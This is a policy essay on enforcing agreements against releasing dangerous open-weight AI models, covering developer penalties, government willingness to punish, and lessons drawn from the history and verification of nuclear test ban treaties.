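Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, but executives decide whether to publish. A personal penalty can deter them even if it is much smaller than the company's fine. Suppose an executive owns 5 per cent of the developer and so would receive $10 million of the $200 million gain. At a 90 per cent chance of punishment, a personal penalty above about $11 million would remove the executive's financial incentive to publish.

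The simplest way to penalize senior executives personally is by contract. They would place some of their shares in escrow and lose them if they approved a forbidden release. The company must not compensate them, or shareholders would bear the penalty instead. A government could also ban the people responsible from running another AI company, which would make it harder for them to close a bankrupt developer and start a new one.

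Prison would be a stronger threat, but criminal charges require much more proof, and an executive may live in a country that won't extradite its citizens. Fear of prison might also lead staff to hide an accidental leak when defenders most need to hear about it. Personal penalties should therefore cover deliberate releases and concealment, and exempt people who promptly report a mistake.

### Who would punish

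Signatories can hold each other's bonds and refuse to share technology, but only governments can impose export controls or market bans. The American and Chinese governments matter most, and neither has said it would punish a developer for publishing dangerous weights.

Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that the US government's voluntary review exempts American open-weight models and covers only closed models with leading hacking abilities. In November the administration declined to give key documents about the review to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

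Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. The first is that a review would be "pretty toothless" because users can remove the safeguards, but that objection doesn't apply to worst-case testing. The second, more persuasive reason is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said he wants the whole world to prefer American ones. A government with that aim would be reluctant to punish the companies it was encouraging.

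China supports open models, but its position is not fully settled. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these two goals, which the government insists on having together.

The Chinese government can stop a release. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) writes that developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before deploying them, and argues that no Chinese company could refuse a demand from the Communist Party. But the assessment also enforces political censorship, so passing it is poor evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risks of those models unacceptable.

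China also gains a lot from open release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March. Webster adds that open models bring Chinese companies attention and investment, and put pressure on their American rivals' prices.

Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem the most likely reason for Beijing to change its mind. Webster considers this quite possible, but thinks open models pose little threat to party rule because the state closely monitors domestic networks. FDD (2026), an American research institute, reported in July that China was debating export controls on its own models. Chinese authorities were also investigating Manus, an AI startup linked to Meta, over its attempt to leave the country. The Manus case shows that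 Beijing is willing to act against a technology company that defies it, although the case concerns keeping technology in China rather than public safety.

Countries that suffer the harm may have little power to respond. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. South Korea could sanction the developer of a model used in such attacks, but it would need support from larger markets or chip suppliers to make the sanctions effective.

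### Whether the punisher would follow through

A government that punishes a breach may lose more than it expected. When a ban on Chinese open-weight models seemed possible in July, nearly 200 American startups wrote to the government to oppose it, arguing that it would raise small companies' costs. A government that cut off a developer's chip supply would reduce sales for its own chip makers. These costs would come immediately, but the penalty might not deter a later breach.

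The government that would punish the developer may also benefit from the released model. Its companies can use the weights for free, its researchers can study them, and its security services may find them useful. It would keep these benefits even if it punished the developer, but it may treat the breach as less urgent because some of its own voters gained from it, and so prefer a warning or a small settlement.

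A developer that expects the government to hesitate to impose the penalty will discount the threat. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the panel finds a breach but only a 30 per cent chance that the government then acts, the overall chance of punishment is 27 per cent. To deter a breach worth $200 million to the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $741 million, compared with $222 million if the government were certain to act. A government that hesitates to impose $222 million would surely hesitate more over $741 million, so raising the penalty can make the threat less believable.

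Automatic penalties are better than penalties that depend on whether the signatories still want to punish the developer. The holder of a bond can pay it out as soon as the panel's decision becomes final. Cloud companies could write automatic penalties into their contracts, and a purchasing law could exclude the developer unless legislators voted to readmit it. Somebody could still repeal the law or ignore the contract, but forgiving the developer would then require a public decision.

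Several modest penalties may also work better than a large one. A $150 million bond with a 95 per cent chance of payment has an expected cost of $142.5 million. A 60 per cent chance of losing cloud services worth $100 million adds $60 million. Neither penalty alone would deter a breach worth $200 million, but together they have an expected cost of $202.5 million.

### Larger penalties for more dangerous models

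If every breach carries the same penalty, a developer that has decided to publish a forbidden model may as well publish its most dangerous one. Economists call the incentive to choose a lesser offence "marginal deterrence".

Suppose a developer has two models above the red line and plans to publish one of them. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Milder model | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
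| Gain from publishing | 120 | 150 |
| Result with an expected penalty of 100 for either | 20 | 50 |
| Result with expected penalties of 100 and 140 | 20 | 10 |

The developer publishes the more dangerous model if both models carry the same penalty, and the milder model if the penalty is larger for the more dangerous one. Neither schedule prevents a breach, but the second limits the damage.

If the developer's assets cap its expected penalty at 100, the agreement can make the penalties differ only by reducing the one for the milder model, say to 60. After penalties, the developer would then gain 60 from releasing the milder model and 50 from releasing the other. But a second developer that stood to gain only 80 from a mild breach would publish, although a penalty of 100 would have stopped it. The agreement should therefore raise the penalty for the more serious breach where it can, and lower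 the penalty for the milder one only for developers that can't pay more.

The penalty should depend on what evaluators can measure at release, such as how far the model exceeds the threshold and how much hardware it needs. Harm may take years to appear, and investigators may never trace it to the model. The penalty could be smaller if an equally dangerous model was already available for download.

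### A reason to stop after a breach

A developer that has published forbidden weights can still make matters worse by releasing a version without refusals, software for running attacks, or a smaller model that needs only a few chips. It can also help by taking down its own copy, asking hosts to do the same, and telling defenders what the model does best. Early removal may keep the weights from some opportunists who would not search hard for another copy, though it can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

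An agreement should keep some of the penalty in reserve, because a developer that has already lost its whole bond and every customer it could lose has no financial reason to help. North Korea, for instance, carried out more nuclear tests after the United Nations imposed sanctions.

Reducing the penalty for good behaviour after a breach can weaken the original threat. A developer that knew it could publish, remove the file after a week and recover half of a $225 million bond would be risking only half the bond. The immediate loss must therefore be enough to deter the first breach by itself. For example, if the developer would gain $200 million by publishing and had a 90 per cent chance of being punished, it could post $300 million, lose $225 million for publishing, and lose the other $75 million only if it released more or refused to help contain the damage. Exclusion from markets could likewise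 last two years, with two more for each further release.

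## What nuclear test ban treaties show

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear tests since 1955, and the results are a natural precedent for agreements on model weights. A nuclear test, like a weight release, is a discrete act. Other countries can often detect it from thousands of kilometres away. The testing country can't undo it, because its engineers keep what they learned and any fallout stays in the environment. The table shows four attempts to limit testing.

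| Arrangement | What it ruled out | How others would detect a breach | How a party could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Each country's own instruments | By announcing it |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each country's own instruments | Three months' notice |
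| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | American and Soviet underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Each country's own instruments, with joint measurement added in 1990 | Six months' notice |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | An international network, plus on-site inspection once the treaty is in force | Six months' notice |

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

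The early negotiators disagreed about whether a promise to stop testing needed inspections. The official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes an October 1956 letter in which the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that inspections were unnecessary. Instruments abroad would record any explosion, he wrote, so the whole world would know if a government broke its promise. President Eisenhower answered that a country as vast as the Soviet Union could hide all but the largest tests.

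Bulganin's argument applies much better to releasing model weights than it did to testing bombs, because a developer can hardly release a model to the public in secret. But exposure deters only developers that mind it more than they value the release.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a control system with 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Nobody built the system. Instead, the three nuclear powers stopped testing that November while they negotiated.

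The moratorium consisted of public statements, each with its own caveats, and no signed agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before it tested. The Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, carried out its first test in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet government then warned that further French tests might compel it to test as well. France held off, but on August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing anyway. It tested two days later, and the United States followed within about two weeks.

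The moratorium lasted almost three years without inspections, longer than sceptics of voluntary promises might expect. It also shows that an outsider's conduct can be a useful excuse, even after the outsider has stopped. The Soviet Union could not have prepared a series of tests in two days, so it must have been preparing while it still observed the moratorium. A developer with a finished model would need even less preparation to release it.

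### 1963: a ban on what others could detect

Underground testing was the main obstacle to a treaty, because seismic instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The two sides also argued about the size of the area to inspect and who would be on the inspection teams. At one point the Soviet Union proposed replacing the control commission's single administrator with a council of three that could act only unanimously.

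In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their test ban treaty and finished it within ten days. The treaty covered only the environments that both sides believed they could already monitor. A country could still test underground if no radioactive debris spread beyond its borders.

According to the State Department history, the ban extends to "any other nuclear explosion" because, without further controls, outsiders could not tell a weapon test from an explosion meant to dig a canal. The parties also promised not to cause, encourage or take part in forbidden tests anywhere else. An agreement on weights needs both kinds of provision. It needs the first because publishing a model "for research" has the same effect as publishing it for profit. Without the second, a developer could help a friendly company release weights that the developer had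 promised to withhold.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign and continued to test in the atmosphere for years. An agreement that banned only publicly posting weights could have a similar result if developers sent private copies to hundreds of business partners instead.

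Extending the ban later proved very hard. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties, and when other countries convened a conference in 1991 to add underground tests to the ban, the United States made clear it would block the change. A party may leave on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". None of the original three has used this clause.

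### 1974: a limit with a number in it

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice rather than one experts derived from a danger that began at that yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, and then the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted overnight on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons. Developers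 who negotiate a capability threshold will face the same pressure to set it just above whatever they plan to release next.

The limit took effect on March 31, 1976, almost 21 months after the two leaders signed the treaty. In the meantime, the United States tested prototypes with yields two to seven times the limit, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union was doing much the same.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) let each side monitor the other with its own instruments, prohibited interference with those instruments and required both sides to answer inquiries. It ran for renewable five-year terms. A party could withdraw on six months' notice, but had to state which extraordinary events justified withdrawal.

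A separate understanding, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, since weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers expected. The allowance was reasonable because a test slightly over the limit gave the country that ran it little military advantage. A similar clause would be a bad one for an agreement on weights, because evaluators can measure a model before anyone else has it, while a bomb's designers have to set it off to learn its true yield.

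### How seismologists estimated yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, m, from the P waves that reach many stations:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest amplitude in the first few seconds of the signal, T is the length of one wave cycle, and C corrects for the distance to the station. They then convert the average magnitude into a yield of q kilotons, using a formula fitted to earlier explosions whose yields they know:

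m = a + b log q + s

The United States worked out a and b from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The last term, s, corrects for the rock under a different test site, and it caused the most trouble. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb looks bigger if it explodes in Kazakhstan.

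In 1965, American scientists had seen how large this effect could be when they tested an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula put the bomb's yield at 300 kilotons.

The US government kept its values of a and b secret, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose b is 0.75 and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Someone who ignores the difference will overestimate yields by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons will appear to be about 377 kilotons. Someone who applies only half of the correction will get about 238 kilotons.

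### Why the Americans saw violations

In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. But this made legal tests near the limit look like breaches. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

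Even with the right correction, individual measurements vary. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests several bombs at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of them will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

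Some officials treated this uncertainty as room to cheat. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, and a country that cheats can't control which way the error goes. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21 per cent chance of measuring 150 or less, but five such tests have only about a 0.04 per cent chance of all doing so.

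By contrast, *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative research institute the Heritage Foundation, argued that the Carter administration had introduced the site correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that this made tests of around 300 kilotons legal. The Alaskan test had revealed the effect more than a decade before the correction was introduced, although the timing does look convenient. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* also confirmed a large bias between the sites, using a different kind of wave on Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982.

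Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, and van der Vink had also directed the congressional study, so their agreement with the study is weak evidence that it was right. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory also found, in its statistical work, that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. This is better evidence, because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union.

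### What joint measurement settled

The two governments could have removed most of the systematic error by calibration, which means comparing seismic signals with explosions whose yields both sides know. The 1974 treaty's protocol required them to exchange such data, including data on two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate declined to ratify because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and this blocked the exchange that could have reduced those doubts. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many experts also wanted a way to check any yields the Soviet Union supplied.

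President Reagan's administration preferred to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the yield. The administration said the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb can change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

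Seismic methods could do about as well after calibration. Combining several kinds of wave also helps, provided their errors are independent. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the factor for their combination is

F = e<sup>ln K/√Z</sup>

Combining three methods that each estimate a test's yield to within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.5. For a 150-kiloton test, that narrows the range from 75–300 kilotons to 100–225 kilotons.

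In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. On-site CORRTEX measurements of the American test in Nevada reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American breach of the 150-kiloton limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. American officials said the test was clearly within the limit, and they were probably right, since both results were well within the margins of error. But the episode made it much harder to treat a reading slightly above 150 as proof of cheating.

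American scientists had also put seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986, under an agreement between an environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Researchers could compare four of them with measurements from Norway, and the figures matched to within 30 per cent.

In February 1990 the US government dropped the phrase "likely" violations from its annual report. The Senate Intelligence Committee records that the two presidents signed new verification protocols that June. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocols provide for seismic monitoring of every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990.

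The Soviet Union carried out its last test on October 24, seven weeks before the procedure for settling the dispute over its tests was ready. Joint measurement was only part of the reason the dispute was settled, because the Cold War was also ending and both governments wanted agreements.

Evaluators of AI models have an equivalent of the Nevada formula. Suppose a Chinese institute gives a published model a hacking score of 30, while an American one, which fine-tunes more aggressively, gives it 45. The Chinese institute then gives a new model 50, and the American one gives it 66. They nearly agree on how much higher the new model scores than the published one, by 20 points in the Chinese tests and 21 in the American, even though their scores for the new model are 16 points apart. If they had calibrated on the published model beforehand, they would have much less to argue about.

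Evaluators also have an advantage over seismologists because they can test the same weights as often as they like, which reduces random error, while a bomb explodes only once. They need this advantage because a developer can release a dangerous model permanently if a noisy evaluation misses it once. If a country cheated regularly on a test ban, the pattern of its tests would soon reveal the cheating.

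### The 1996 treaty and its 44 gatekeepers

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose or size. Each party must also "prohibit and prevent" them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes how negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the unanimity their conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on September 10, 1996.

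The treaty's monitoring network has 337 planned facilities. Seismic stations detect waves in the ground, underwater microphones detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Sixteen laboratories analyse these samples.

If the data are ambiguous, a party may ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty organisation's executive council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to agree. Inspectors should then reach the country within six days of the request. This timetable is far quicker than any of the Cold War arrangements.

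The inspections are not yet available because the treaty is not in force. It can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified it by September 2026, but nine of the 44 had not. The Arms Control Association's earlier *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* listed eight of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

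The rule had a sensible purpose, since a ban would achieve little without the countries able to test. But it gave each of the 44 countries a veto. If each had been 95 per cent likely to ratify, and had decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for five countries.

The monitoring network runs provisionally in the meantime. Daryl Kimball, who directs a group that campaigns for the treaty, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network works better than the negotiators had envisioned. The Deep Cuts Commission points out in *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* that countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty, including the United States and China, are obliged not to act against its purpose.

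A limit of zero avoids arguments about whether an explosion was 140 kilotons or 160, but countries can still disagree about whether a small nuclear explosion happened at all. The United States alleges that China carried out a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which would be 15,000 times smaller than the old limit of 150 kilotons. The available seismic data cannot settle whether the event was a nuclear explosion. An inspection might have helped. The United States is also trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated a decoupled test, in which a country muffles the explosion by setting it off in a large underground space.

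### North Korea's six tests

North Korea never signed the 1996 treaty. It tested in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017, and the monitoring network detected all six explosions. The UN Security Council responded to each with new sanctions.

| Test | Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury imports |
| May 2009 | 1874 | A wider arms embargo and more cargo inspections |
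| February 2013 | 2094 | Restrictions on banking and large cash transfers |
| January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo and limits on coal and iron exports |
| September 2016 | 2321 | A firm cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | A ban on textile exports and limits on oil imports |

The sanctions became much harsher, but the tests continued. The first explosion was probably below one kiloton, while most estimates for the last exceed 100. North Korea has not tested since that last explosion in 2017, but it is hard to attribute this to the sanctions. Its engineers may have learned what they needed by then, the explosion damaged the test site, and diplomacy with the United States began a few months later. The sanctions may also have discouraged other countries from testing, but nobody can observe this directly.

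The strictest measures against North Korea came after it had most of the knowledge it wanted, which supports the case for a penalty large enough to deter the first breach.

### Testing restraint in 2025 and 2026

Apart from North Korea, no country has openly carried out a nuclear test since India and Pakistan in 1998. But in late 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights, and that the department doesn't test nuclear weapons. Russia also threatened to resume testing. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief warned that any resumption could trigger reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

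RT's *Захарова* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order to prepare for nuclear tests a direct threat to the moratorium. The five main nuclear powers held private talks in New York in early October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that France, Britain and the United States had proposed discussing better ways to detect tests of any size. CNN had reported that Washington was considering exchanging test-site visits with China, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any. In the same week, the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

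This is much the same argument as in the 1980s, that uncertainty about very small explosions is a reason to oppose the whole agreement. By November no country had openly resumed explosive testing. Self-interest is probably part of the reason. The experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and has the most data to protect.

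### Where the comparison breaks down

A release of weights is easier to detect and attribute than a small nuclear test. Only a private transfer, or a leak that the developer blames on thieves, raises the kind of doubt that surrounds suspected tests at Lop Nur.

But detecting a release of model weights achieves much less than detecting a nuclear test. The country that carries out a nuclear test learns the most from it. Other countries learn that it happened, not how to build the bomb, and the testing country usually needs more explosions before it has a reliable weapon, so catching the first one leaves time to respond. Publishing weights gives everyone the capability in a single step. The 1996 treaty's 337 facilities are designed to detect tests after they happen, but the parties to an agreement on weights would need to detect preparations for a release.

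The parties also differ. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the materials to make them are scarce and closely guarded. Many companies can train a capable model, and new ones keep appearing. But companies are subject to governments, and no authority has comparable power over governments themselves. A state that wanted to stop a domestic developer from publishing a model would have more power over it than the Security Council had over North Korea.

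Time is the difference that should worry negotiators most. The 1963 treaty took eight years of talks, the 1974 one took 16 years to enter into force, and the 1996 one still has not done so after 30. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only months, so an agreement negotiated at the pace of the test bans would cover models that nobody uses any more.

Nuclear testing has also never been much of a business. The closest it came to commercial use was the peaceful nuclear explosion, which the Soviet Union used more than 100 times for work such as creating underground gas stores. The 1974 treaty did not cover these explosions, so the two countries had to negotiate a companion treaty in 1976, with the same 150-kiloton limit, to prevent disguised weapon tests. Neither government gave up a large industry by accepting these limits, whereas a developer that withholds its best open model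 may be giving up its main source of customers.

### Which features transfer

The duty to "prohibit and prevent" explosions under a party's jurisdiction is worth copying almost word for word. If the American and Chinese governments each took on the same duty for releases of dangerous weights, a developer could not escape an agreement by declining to sign it, and each government would be responsible to the other for its own companies' releases.

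The parties should first calibrate their tests, before anyone has a disputed model to release. They could choose three or four published models, have every participating institute run the agreed worst-case tests on them, and explain any differences in the results. Neither the exchange of these results nor the rest of the monitoring should depend on ratification. Monitoring can run provisionally while governments argue about the text, as the 1996 test ban treaty's network does.

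The 96-hour deadline in the inspection rules is about right for an industry in which a closed period may last eleven days, but a council vote is a poor way to decide whether evaluators may examine a model. In the 1950s the United States wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible, and automatic fact-finding is both easier and more important for model weights. Delivering the model for testing should be a routine condition of every release near the threshold, so that a request for it does not imply wrongdoing.

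The entry-into-force rule is a reason to require only a few developers to sign a conditional pledge before it takes effect. If the pledge can take effect before all of them have signed, those bound by it should have a right to leave when a holdout publishes a dangerous model.

The withdrawal clauses are the part of the test ban treaties least suited to an agreement on open-weight models. A party to the 1963 or 1974 treaty could leave if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger, and under a similar clause a developer facing bankruptcy would quickly decide the same. Six months' notice is a long time for a nuclear test site, but it is about one generation of open models, so a developer could give notice when it began training a model and be free to publish it soon after finishing. The duty to withhold should therefore continue after withdrawal for every model whose training began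 before the notice expired.
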